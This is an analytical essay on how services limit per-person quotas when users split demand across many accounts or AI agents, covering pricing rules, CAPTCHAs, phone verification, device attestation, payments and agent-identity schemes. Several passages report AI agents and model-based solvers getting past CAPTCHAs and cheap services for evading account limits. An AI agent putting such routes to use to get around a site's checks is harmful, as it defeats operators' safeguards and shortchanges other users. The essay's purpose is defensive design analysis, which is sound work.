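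Briscoe proposed holding users accountable for the congestion they cause. If both users send at the rates they want, demand is 500 kilobits per second and the link can't carry 50 of it, so congestion is 10 per cent. Over half a second, the lighter user, sending at 200, causes 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 kilobits of congestion, and the heavier user, sending at 300, causes 15. If the heavier user split the traffic into three flows of 100, each would cause five kilobits, so the total would still be 15. An internet provider could cap the congestion that each subscription covers in a month. A customer could double the allowance by taking out two subscriptions, but would have to pay twice.

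The Network Working Group responded in a memo that rough equality between flows is an appropriate goal for simple traffic without special guarantees, though not the only possible or desirable one. That is reasonable as long as most people let their software set the number of flows, but less so when users, or agents working for them, choose the number to get more capacity.

### Rules that splitting can't beat

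Economists call an allocation rule false-name-proof if no participant can ever gain by using several names or misstating their preferences. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) showed in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that a well-known auction lacks this property, even though it gives bidders no reason to lie about what the goods are worth to them. The auction sells the goods to whoever values them most and charges each winner for the loss their participation causes the other bidders.

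In one example, a bidder values each of two goods at $7, and a rival will pay $12 for the pair but nothing for a single good. If the bidder uses one name, it wins both goods and pays $12, the value the rival loses. If it uses two names that each bid $7 for one good, both names win. If one of the names were absent, the rival would win and gain $12. With both present, the rival gets nothing and the other name gains $7, so each name pays $12 − $7 = $5, for a total of $10.

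Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction in which people bid on combinations of goods can both be false-name-proof and always give the goods to those who value them most. The auction in the example resists false names if the goods are identical and no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. Interchangeable booking slots may meet these conditions, but selling them this way favours customers with more money.

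Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015) proved in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting* that no rule can be false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by claiming under extra names, and also guarantee each of n claimants at least 1/n of a divisible resource, as that claimant values it. If two people want all of the resource equally, the guarantee requires giving each of them half. If one of them adds a false name, it requires a split into thirds, and that person gets two of them. Tsuruta and colleagues also devised a false-name-proof rule under which no claimant prefers another's portion, but each claimant's portion shrinks exponentially as the number of claimants grows.

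*Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) studied a less drastic rule for deciding whose job a shared server runs first. The rule draws the job to run last at random, with a probability proportional to its size, and then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. If the server instead runs the shortest job first, the six-hour job in the earlier example has to wait for the four-hour job and finishes after ten hours. But if its owner splits it into two three-hour jobs, both run before the four-hour job and are done after six hours.

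Under Moulin's rule, the six-hour job has a 60 per cent chance of running last, so its average finishing time is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 hours. If the user splits it in half, the chance that one of the halves runs last is still 30 + 30 = 60 per cent, and the average time to finish both is still 8.4 hours. The user can't gain by splitting the job further if only the average wait matters.

This method adds some delay. Total delay can be up to twice the minimum, although in this example the two average finishing times add up to 14.8 hours, compared with 14 when the shortest job runs first. Splitting a job can also delay other people's jobs without helping the person who splits it. When the six-hour job is split in two, the four-hour job's average finishing time rises from 6.4 to about 7.4 hours.

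Moulin's rule works with hours of processing and Briscoe's congestion count with bits of traffic, so neither depends on how many accounts a user has. For the same reason, neither limits each person to an equal share, so a user with 100 times as much work can still take much more of the server. An operator that wants to limit each person to ten slots has to learn which accounts belong to the same person, or require something for each account that one person can't supply in bulk.

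### Costs paid once and costs paid every month

A limit's anchor is the scarce thing an operator ties the limit to. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) examined which anchors make it expensive to pose as many participants for a long time. They had cryptocurrency networks in mind, where computing power or money determines a participant's influence, but their way of measuring cost also applies to quotas. They define C(s,T) as the minimum cost of having the influence of s independent participants for T consecutive periods.

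Four properties of an anchor can make it cheap, in the long run, to pose as many participants. Suppose a service uses deposits as its anchor and gives customers ten slots a month for every $50 they keep in their accounts.

- **Divisible:** a customer with $5,000 can spread it over any number of accounts.
- **Additive:** the customer's total quota depends only on the total deposit, however many accounts it is spread over.
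- **Reusable:** the same $50 counts again next month.
- **Transferable:** the customer can move the money from one account to another.

If r is the amount that one participant needs, an anchor with all four properties gives

C(s,T) ≤ sr + h(s,T),

where h is the cost of coordinating the identities. Maleki and colleagues assume that h grows more slowly than s × T, so C(s,T) does too. Apart from coordination, the splitter pays once, and the cost per participant per month falls towards zero as the months go by.

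The result is different if each participant needs a separate supply of the anchor, nobody can transfer that supply to another identity, and it expires at the end of each period. Then every identity needs at least r in every period, and

C(s,T) ≥ srT.

Suppose a second service gives ten slots a month to each account whose holder completes a half-hour task live that month, and that half an hour of the holder's time is worth $10. The table compares the cost of posing as 100 customers at the two services, excluding coordination costs.

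| Months | Deposit, total | Deposit, per account per month | Monthly task, total | Monthly task, per account per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $50.00 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 12 | $5,000 | $4.17 | $12,000 | $10 |
| 60 | $5,000 | $0.83 | $60,000 | $10 |

The deposit is the stronger deterrent for the first four months, and the monthly task is stronger from the sixth. The theorems therefore show which anchor eventually deters more, but the deposit might be the greater obstacle for an attacker who wants to take all of a single month's slots.

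Additivity matters because a rule that favours small accounts can make splitting more attractive. Maleki and colleagues exclude such rules from their theorem and give the square root as an example. If an account's quota were the square root of its deposit in dollars, a customer with $400 would get 20 slots from one account but 40 by splitting the money evenly across four.

Both proofs take only a few lines because the result follows almost immediately from the definitions. If every identity needs a fresh supply in every period, the total supply needed grows with the number of identities and the number of periods. The hard part is finding an anchor that fits this assumption. Maleki and colleagues say the guarantee holds only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential and automated agents can't generate it. They leave open how quickly the guarantee weakens when this is only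 partly true.

AI agents make this condition harder to meet. If an agent can do the half-hour task for ten cents, 100 accounts cost $120 a year instead of $12,000. The cost still grows in proportion to s × T, but it is too low to deter anyone. Even without an agent, one person could do the task for all 100 accounts in 50 hours a month. The service could prevent this by checking who does the task or by scheduling it for everyone at the same hour, which works much like Douceur's requirement of simultaneous testing.

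### Anchors that principals can't stockpile or transfer

Operators should therefore tie quotas to something that principals can neither stockpile nor transfer. If accounts stay valid indefinitely, a principal can open 100 of them over the winter, when demand is low, and use them all when popular slots come out in June. An operator can prevent this by making each account qualify again every epoch and letting unused allowances lapse. Margolin and Levine's recurring fee also makes accounts cost more the longer they are held, but money is transferable, so a rich principal can still pay 100 fees.

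Some services can prevent transfer more easily than others. A clinic can put the patient's name on each appointment and check it at the door, which makes 900 appointments nearly worthless to someone who can attend only a few. A company that hosts AI models can't do the same, because one account's output is just as useful to anyone else who receives it. It has to stop people from transferring their access, which is difficult if they are willing to rent out their credentials.

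A credential that a person obtains once and uses for years is reusable, like the deposit, so its protection depends almost entirely on the holder not passing it on. Frequent renewal would create repeated work for anyone who collects such credentials, but also for honest users. In the example of the monthly task, 100 honest customers would together spend 50 hours a month proving that they are still there. A yearly task would take a twelfth of that time, but it would also reduce the work of maintaining each false account to a twelfth.

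## What an extra account costs: addresses, puzzles, phone numbers, devices and payments

In the booking example, an extra account brought in $100 worth of slots a month and was assumed to cost $1. Real services tie their limits to network addresses, puzzles, phone numbers, devices or payments, and researchers have measured what it costs to get past some of these limits. Most of the prices they found are well below $1.

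### Network addresses

Every request reaches a service from an internet address, so a service can set a limit per address without requiring a login. The address shows which connection a request came through, but for most of the web's history, sites counted each address as one user (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*).

A count of IP addresses can now overstate or understate the number of users. IPv4 addresses, the older type, have run short, so many internet providers put large numbers of customers behind a single one (carrier-grade network address translation). VPNs, which relay their subscribers' traffic, also put many users behind one address. One IPv4 address may therefore represent hundreds or even thousands of users, according to Giotsas and Fayed in *One IP address, many users*, an article from the network company Cloudflare. If 500 people share an address and a booking service allows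 ten bookings per address, the first person to book ten slots shuts out the other 499.

Users in countries that obtained few IPv4 addresses have to share them more, and Cloudflare's research found that these users are more likely to be throttled or blocked, according to Slashdot's *ISPs More Likely To Throttle Netizens Who Connect Through Carrier-Grade NAT*. Porcelli adds that sites most often challenge people who share an address, especially users of Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from.

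Someone who wants many addresses can use residential proxies, commercial services that relay traffic through household connections, so that one program's requests seem to come from many homes. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords on other people's accounts. It found that 65 per cent of the attacks used such proxies and paid puzzle-solving services, although 85 per cent of the targeted organisations had bot detection. The newer IPv6 addresses are so plentiful that a home connection usually gets a block of at least 2⁶⁴ of them, so a service has to count requests by block rather than by address.

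Agents make addresses even less informative. An agent in a data centre may share its address with agents working for other people, while one principal's 900 agents can use 900 addresses. A limit per address still helps stop a flood of requests from a single machine, but it doesn't reliably limit one person's share.

### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a site sets on the assumption that people can solve it and programs can't. A correct answer doesn't show whether the same person has already solved 50 others, so even a puzzle that no program could solve would be a weak limit on accounts. If each puzzle takes 30 seconds, one person can solve enough for 99 extra accounts in under an hour, or pay others to do it. Porcelli notes that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand.

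Ousat and colleagues tested seven of today's commercial solver services. They set up seven websites, each with a login form behind a different configuration of four widely used checks, and kept them online for more than eight months before the final measurements. They then sent each site's challenge to every service that claimed to handle it, until each pairing had 100 completed trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the company behind the check accepted the result.

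| Check | Services offering it | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, two forms | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 and 53 seconds |
| Cloudflare Turnstile, two forms | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 and 17 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63% | 18 seconds |

The puzzle-solving services charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. At the highest price, solving the puzzles for 99 extra booking accounts would cost about 50 cents.

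The exception, reCAPTCHA v3, gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour, instead of setting a puzzle. By default, sites accept scores above 0.5. The solver services succeeded against it 23 per cent of the time on average. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of the four checks on 35,786 of the 350,174 home pages they examined, and reCAPTCHA v3, the most common, accounted for 67 per cent of those. The number of sites using the checks is probably higher, since sites often put them on inner pages.

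The researchers also gave six off-the-shelf AI agents 20 attempts at each site. Manus never got in. Comet declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication, so its failures reflect its safety policy and are weak evidence about its ability. Browser-Use and Skyvern, which have built-in CAPTCHA solvers, got past several puzzles. Only NanoBrowser, which runs inside its user's own browser, consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3.

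Further tests, which brought the total to eight agents, suggested that reCAPTCHA v3 mainly scores the history of the account and browser behind a visit. Once an agent could use a trusted account, the check added no measurable cost to later attempts. The trust is reusable, in the sense that Maleki and colleagues use for anchors. Ousat and colleagues already had such an account, so they didn't measure what one costs to build up or buy. An operator would need to know that price, which could be well above the price of a puzzle.

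Operators can also change their puzzles, but Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, found that this may not help for long. They combined a fast image recogniser with a slower model that can interpret unfamiliar pictures. The recogniser passes images it can't identify to the slower model and is then trained on the answers. They used a collection of 15,172 images of 16 kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, and the system was right 85.4 per cent of the time on images neither model had seen. The recogniser solved about 70 per cent of the challenges alone, which made the system roughly three times as fast as using only the slower model.

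Salman and Bicakci then altered the images to mislead the recogniser, as an operator might. Its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to zero, while the slower model's was still 75 per cent. After retraining on the slower model's answers, the recogniser reached 65 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when it trained on correct answers. In a simulated year in which the operator altered the images afresh each month, it recovered every time, though not completely. A real operator could also change the type of puzzle or block the client, but a new defence of this kind seems to work for weeks rather than years.

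*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes 27 new families of puzzles that people find easy and current models tend to overthink. Harder puzzles can help, since one of the two services that offered to solve the hard version of hCaptcha failed 42 per cent of the time. But even if a puzzle defeats every model, someone can still pay a person to solve it. Such a puzzle also blocks an agent that is booking a single slot for a customer who can't see the screen.

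AI didn't make puzzles cheap to solve, either. Salman and Bicakci put the cost of an earlier solver based on GPT-4o at $24 per thousand solutions, nearly five times the highest price Ousat and colleagues found at the solver services.

### Phone numbers

Many services text a code to a new user's phone and ask the user to enter it. This shows that someone could receive a message at that number at that moment. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications to people who want extra accounts.

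The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks this market's prices daily. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), which presents the research behind it. The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the index uses four of these at a time and keeps the others in reserve. The averages below cover July 2024 to July 2025. The last column gives the price of 99 extra accounts, enough to take all of the booking service's slots, which are worth $10,000.

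| Country of the number | Average price per verification | 99 extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $488 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $321 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |

Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram cost $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02.

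These are asking prices, and some vendors' numbers often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 per cent with another. They attribute much of the difference to whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms block. If a buyer had to pay for every failed attempt, a success rate of 21 per cent would raise the US price from $0.26 to about $1.24 per verified account. That still leaves a large profit on a quota worth $100. If the quota were worth only $2, a splitter could still profit from American numbers but not from Japanese or Australian ones.

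If a service accepts phone numbers from any country, its protection depends on the price in the cheapest one. The researchers found indirect evidence of this in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, where other users can see an account's number and therefore its country. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can be used in another without people noticing.

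Governments can raise the price of verifications for every service at once. The Cambridge researchers attribute high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. After Russia banned third-party registration of accounts, vendors suspended sales of Russian verifications as of September 2025. A drawback of identification rules is that they tie every phone number to a named person.

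Porcelli objects to phone numbers and similar anchors because they cost an attacker as much as they cost a user. Phone numbers cost an attacker even less per account. Anton Dek, one of the leaders of the Cambridge study, points out that a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor spreads its cost over many sales. An honest customer without a phone has to buy one and pay for the line. If members of a household share one number, only the first may be able to register.

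Verification by text message hardly slows agents down, because a principal can let an agent read the code. The remaining barrier is the price of the phone number.

### Devices

A phone or laptop costs far more than a phone number. Manufacturers embed keys in the hardware of many devices and use them to confirm to others that a device is genuine and runs approved software, which is called device attestation. Apple has used it since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which let people with Apple devices skip CAPTCHAs.

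When a site asks for a token, Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and a separate issuer signs the token without seeing its content. The browser passes the token to the site, which checks the signature. The site can't tell which device sent the token or use tokens to link two visits. Each device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, which Apple renews. If an owner's 900 agents all use one phone, they share that phone's allowance.

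A second allowance requires a second device, but the owner can keep using that device to collect more allowances. Suppose a used phone costs $200 and lasts two years. That is about $8.33 a month, or about 42 cents a month per service if the phone collects allowances at 20 services. This is still a much better deterrent than a ten-cent verification, especially where the quota is worth little. Rationing by device also gives a larger share to people who own several. An agent in a data centre has no device of its own, so a site that requires tokens will reject it unless it can use its principal's.

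Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepts that Private Access Tokens protect privacy and have shown that rate limits work. But it objects to who controls the hardware, because attestation works only if the manufacturer keeps the final say over what runs on the device. If sites widely required attestation, people could use the web only with expensive hardware from a few vendors and software those vendors allow. Someone who installed another operating system on an old laptop would be shut out, even if they used the web very little.

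Google had proposed a more direct version, Web Environment Integrity, and dropped it in 2023. It would have told sites which browser, device and operating system a visitor was using. Mozilla argues that if sites had then admitted only approved browsers, building a new browser would have become virtually impossible. Mozilla has a commercial interest in this as a browser maker, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

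According to Mozilla, Apple couldn't simply open its system to other anchors, because the tokens' privacy depends on the issuer and the party that vouches for the device not comparing records. If any website could take either role, nobody could count on that.

Mozilla would rather let sites choose among many anchors, including email addresses, phone numbers, paid subscriptions and established accounts. PACT, the scheme it is developing with others, is based on this idea. Mozilla calls email addresses and phone numbers "naturally scarce", which is hard to reconcile with verifications that cost ten cents. Ousat and colleagues recommend device attestation because an attacker can't easily move it elsewhere. It is hard to move because the manufacturer controls it, which is what Mozilla dislikes, so an operator that wants a more open anchor will probably have to accept a weaker one.

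### Proof of work

A service can also require each client to do some computation, which doesn't take an account, phone or approved device. In a proof-of-work scheme, the service sends the client a random challenge. The client tries different numbers, combining each with the challenge and running the pair through a standard scrambling function, until the result begins with d zeros in binary. There is no known shortcut, so this takes about 2ᵈ tries on average. The service can check the answer with a single calculation.

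With d = 20, the client needs about a million tries. A phone that makes 100,000 tries a second takes about ten seconds, and a server 500 times as fast takes about 0.02 seconds. If that server costs $1 an hour to rent, it solves roughly 170,000 challenges per dollar. To make an extra account cost $1, the operator would have to set a challenge that keeps the server busy for an hour. The phone would need 500 hours, or about three weeks, to solve the same challenge.

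This is the gap in resources that Douceur identified, and no setting of d removes it. Proof of work can add a noticeable amount of computation to millions of requests while hardly affecting a visitor who sends a few. It can't limit a person to ten slots without first driving away everyone with an old phone. It also doesn't distinguish people from agents, since a program does the calculation for both.

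### Payments and the argument over fairness

Agents can now pay for each request. x402, a payment standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is named after the web's rarely used status code 402, "Payment Required". A service answers a request with a price, the agent's wallet authorises the payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. Because no person has to approve each purchase, charges of a fraction of a cent become practical. x402 handled 100 million payments in its first six months, according to DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*.

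The engineer in that interview argues that payment can't ration scarce things fairly, because agents that pay on their own can buy up all the tickets to an event. He works on AgentKit, which adds proof of personhood to x402, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He offers no measurements. The booking service is a test case for his argument.

Suppose the service sells its 1,000 slots to the highest bidders. Ninety-nine customers each want ten slots and would pay up to $20 a slot, and one rich customer wants 900 and would pay $25 a slot. The rich customer gets 900 slots and the others share the remaining 100, about one each. This is the same division as in the opening example, so the engineer is right that payment doesn't prevent it.

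Payment makes the number of accounts irrelevant, because 900 bids of $25 win whether they come from one account or 900. Prices also reveal need, which quotas can't, since people who badly want a slot will pay more than those who would merely like one, and nobody has to prove who they are. Prices discourage waste too. An agent that checks a page every second makes 86,400 requests a day, which at one cent each would cost its principal $864. Most principals would settle for a check every hour, at 24 cents a day. If the service sells computing time, it can spend the income on more processors.

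Charging for slots works best when customers have similar means or the operator can add capacity. Otherwise, the service could protect poorer customers by charging each person $1 for each of the first ten slots and $50 for every further one. A customer who wants 900 slots would pay $10 + 890 × $50 = $44,510, but could pay only $900 by splitting the order across 90 accounts. Giving everyone an equal budget of vouchers has the same problem. A price can therefore restrain demand without identifying anyone, but an operator that charges less for each person's first few slots needs a way to count people.

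### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

One documented case of using many accounts to get around per-account controls comes from the sale of access to AI models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own.

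The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Someone who asks Claude 30 questions a day reaches that number in just over three weeks, so a cap low enough to stop the average account would also have stopped many ordinary customers. Usage varied widely, however. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out to more than 3,400 exchanges each.

The companies reached Claude through resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The companies also used the accounts because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the case doesn't show how many they would have needed just to get around usage limits.

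Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Such links let an operator close accounts in groups instead of one at a time.

It didn't end the practice. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is up to about 850 exchanges per account per day, so this operation relied more on heavy use of each account than on the number of accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. If that holds up, an operator can make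 extra accounts much less useful even while they are cheap to open.

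## Identifying an agent and the party it works for

A site can't tell from a network address or a solved puzzle whose software sent a request or whom that software works for. Companies that run agents have begun to sign their agents' requests so that sites can recognise the company. Identifying the customer an agent serves is harder, because doing so can expose the customer's identity to every site the agent visits.

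### What a signed request proves

Sites have long recognised automated visitors by their network addresses and by the User-Agent, a line of text in which a program gives its own name. Anyone can copy another company's User-Agent, and a data centre's addresses often belong to a landlord that rents them to many companies. A scheme called Web Bot Auth uses a digital signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

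1. The agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file on its website.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is contacting, the web address of the key file, and the times when the signature starts and expires.
3. The site fetches the key file, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature with the public key.
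4. If the signature is valid, the site treats the address of the key file as the sender's identifier. It can log, limit or block that identifier as it would a network address.

The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the identifier is the file's address, not the key. The site and the operator don't need any prior arrangement.

A valid signature proves only that someone with one of the published keys signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. Meunier and Major also say that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, since the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The owner of a single domain can create thousands of names under it, each with its own key file, so a site can't safely give every new identifier a fresh allowance.

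Copied signatures are a smaller problem. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, but a minimal signature isn't tied to a particular page. Anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it at the same site until it expires, and a site that counts requests by identifier would count those requests as the operator's. An operator can reduce the risk by signing more of the request and setting short expiry times.

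### One platform, many users

A search engine's crawler works for the company that signs its requests. An agent that books flights usually works for a customer of the company that signs. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's Jin-Hee Lee named ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members of a "signed agents" category, for traffic that a platform signs but its customers direct.

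Suppose a site allows each platform 10,000 requests an hour, and 2,000 people use one platform's agents to send five requests each, which uses the whole limit. Then one of those people starts 900 agents that together send 30,000 requests. The platform's traffic is now about four times its limit. If the site chooses which requests to accept at random, the other 1,999 people lose about three quarters of theirs, while the person who caused the overload gets about 7,500 through.

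The site could ask the platform to give each customer a separate key. In *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025), Amazon Web Services (AWS) said it planned to move its agent browser to customer-specific keys once the protocol was final. A site could then allow a customer called FinCo 100 requests a minute and block every other signed agent. This works well for a company that wants sites to recognise it, but a private person's key would let them be tracked across every site, which is why Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals.

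Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that large platforms can accept being identifiable in return for reliable access, but people should be able to stay anonymous whether they book concert tickets themselves or have an assistant do it. It also describes a trilemma: access control can have only two of the three properties of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. This is an unproven rule of thumb, but signed requests fit it because they give up anonymity to gain accountability.

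The platform could also count each customer's bookings itself. It knows which account started which agents, so it could refuse a customer's eleventh booking without telling the site who the customer is. But the site has to trust the platform to do this, and a customer with accounts at ten platforms gets ten allowances.

### Linking an agent to its principal

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which it defines roughly as one user's chat session. The ID consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as the company running the system, the system's safety tests, past incidents, and any other instances that this one has created. An investigator who found one agent in an influence campaign could follow the links between instances back to the agent that launched it.

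The instance is a poor unit for a quota. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, regenerating an answer creates a new instance, so a user could reset a limit of ten bookings per instance just by doing that. The relevant attribute for rationing is the user, but Chan and colleagues think that attaching a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as access to critical infrastructure. Even then, the ID could hide the user's identity from everyone but the authorities. They suggest that financial services admit agents without IDs but limit their request rate. This would give people a reason to adopt IDs, but agents without them would remain almost as hard to count.

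*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs with the process IDs that an operating system uses to monitor programs and restrict their resources. An operating system assigns process IDs itself and tracks which program started which, but a website has to rely on what somebody else reports. Attackers could also steal agent IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, addressed the link between agent and user more directly, proposing to extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". An agent would carry a token identifying the user, a token identifying the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorises the agent to do certain things. A site could check all three and hold the user responsible. However, a person with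 two accounts could issue a valid delegation from each, and the site would treat them as two different users.

*AgentID* (Uzua, 2026) comes closer to a working rate limit, but an owner could get around it by registering more agents. Each agent's token names both the agent and its owner, who may be a person or an organisation. The owner registers once and may then register many agents. Uzua lists evasion of rate limits among the threats the protocol should address, yet the standard policies count requests per agent. A sample policy for a bookings page allows each agent 100 requests an hour, so an owner with 900 agents could send 90,000.

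A site could count requests by owner instead, because the token contains an owner number. It would then learn the owner's name with each request and have to decide how much proof of identity to require. Uzua's four levels run from a confirmed email address to checks of a company's registration. The second-lowest requires an email address and a phone number, which is little protection when phone verifications sell for ten cents.

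No finished standard settles how to identify an agent and the party it works for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signed requests. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers authenticating the agent but not the agent's end user. The IETF approved the charter in October 2025, with a target of April 2026 for sending the authentication protocol for final review. According to the IETF's record of the document, the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1, 2026. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes that operators publish a card with an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A site could use the card to spot an agent that exceeds its stated rate, but the card wouldn't divide that rate among the agent's users.

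### Admitting bots without naming them

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, April 2026) takes the opposite approach to signed requests. An operator registers its bot with an attester, an outside body that checks whether the operator meets some condition, such as being a registered company, holding a domain name or paying $100. When the bot visits a site, it proves that the attester approved it and that it hasn't collected an allowance there for the current period. The site then enforces the allowance using anonymous credentials, without learning which of the attester's clients it is serving.

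Rescorla and Barnes are candid about the controls this rules out:

- **Allow and deny lists.** A site can refuse everyone whom an attester approved, but it can't admit or block one bot.
- **Audits.** The site can't link a bot's visits, so it can't build up a record of what that bot has done.
- **Recognising its own contractors.** A site that hires a monitoring service can't use the scheme to confirm that a visiting bot belongs to that service.
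- **Individual limits.** The site must give the same limit to all clients of one attester, because it can't tell them apart.

Sites can still limit each bot's requests, show bots different content than they show people, and admit only bots that meet a condition. A site could recover some of the lost controls if attesters sorted their clients into many narrow groups, but each group would offer less anonymity, and a bot alone in its group would have none.

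Two of the weaknesses that Rescorla and Barnes list affect quotas. First, bots that need different sites can pool their credentials. If one bot wants only site A and another wants only site B, each can lend the other its unused allowance, so both get twice the quota. Second, a bot can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap. In the booking example, even a $100 registration pays for itself if it lasts longer than a month.

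The draft also doesn't settle who should register. If a platform registers as one client, all its customers share one allowance again. If each customer registers, the attester has to detect duplicates among millions of people instead of a few thousand companies. Rescorla and Barnes changed the underlying credential scheme in their July revision but kept the same trade-offs. They warn in both versions that the design hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

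### How sub-agents share a budget

An agent can start other agents, so a limit per principal needs a rule for the agent's descendants. Suppose a principal may send a site 100 requests an hour. Its main agent starts five sub-agents, and each of these starts five more, for a total of 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. If the site gives every agent the full limit, the principal can send 3,100 requests an hour.

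One solution is a shared counter. Every request from any of the 31 agents reduces the same total, and the site refuses all of them once it reaches 100. The alternative is to split the budget down the tree. The main agent might keep ten requests and give 18 to each of its five sub-agents, which each keep three and pass three to each agent they started. The total is

10 + 5 × 3 + 25 × 3 = 100.

| What happens | Shared counter | Split budget |
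|---|---|---|
| One of the 25 lowest agents needs 20 requests and the others need none | It gets 20 | It gets 3, and 97 go unused |
| One of those 25 malfunctions and sends 1,000 requests | It can use all 100 | It uses 3, and the others keep 97 |
| One sub-agent registers as a new principal | Up to 200 requests | Up to 200 requests |
| All 30 sub-agents register as new principals | Up to 3,100 requests | Up to 3,100 requests |

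The shared counter wastes no quota, but it lets one faulty agent stall the rest. One compromise is to keep the shared total of 100 and cap each agent at, say, 20. The caps add up to 620, but the principal still can't exceed 100, and a faulty agent leaves at least 80 for the others.

The methods also need different information. For a shared counter, every request must carry a label that points to the same principal, which lets the site link the agents' activities. With a split budget, a parent could give each child a signed voucher for three requests, and the site would check the voucher and make sure nobody used it twice. The site wouldn't need to see the whole tree, but it would still need to know that the original 100 requests belonged to one principal.

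Permission rules alone don't limit how much a group of agents can use in total. Uzua's draft requires that each agent in a chain of delegation have no more permissions than the one before it. An agent with permission to write to a calendar can pass that permission to 1,000 sub-agents and still keep it. But if an agent with a quota of 100 requests gives each of those sub-agents the same quota, together they can make 100,000 requests. A delegation system therefore has to record amounts as well as permissions.

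Neither method works in the last two rows of the table, because a sub-agent that registers as new leaves out its parent's name. The scheduler Duru, which gives each task one share however many helpers it launches, can enforce its limit more easily because one operator runs the whole system. A public website has only a valid registration from an unknown agent, unless it can link that registration to a principal it has already counted, as AgentKit tries to do with verified people.

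### Moltbook's agents and owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, let agents register before any person had claimed them. A person could claim an agent by posting a code on X. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and reported about 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners. They also reported that the site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could create agents in a simple loop.

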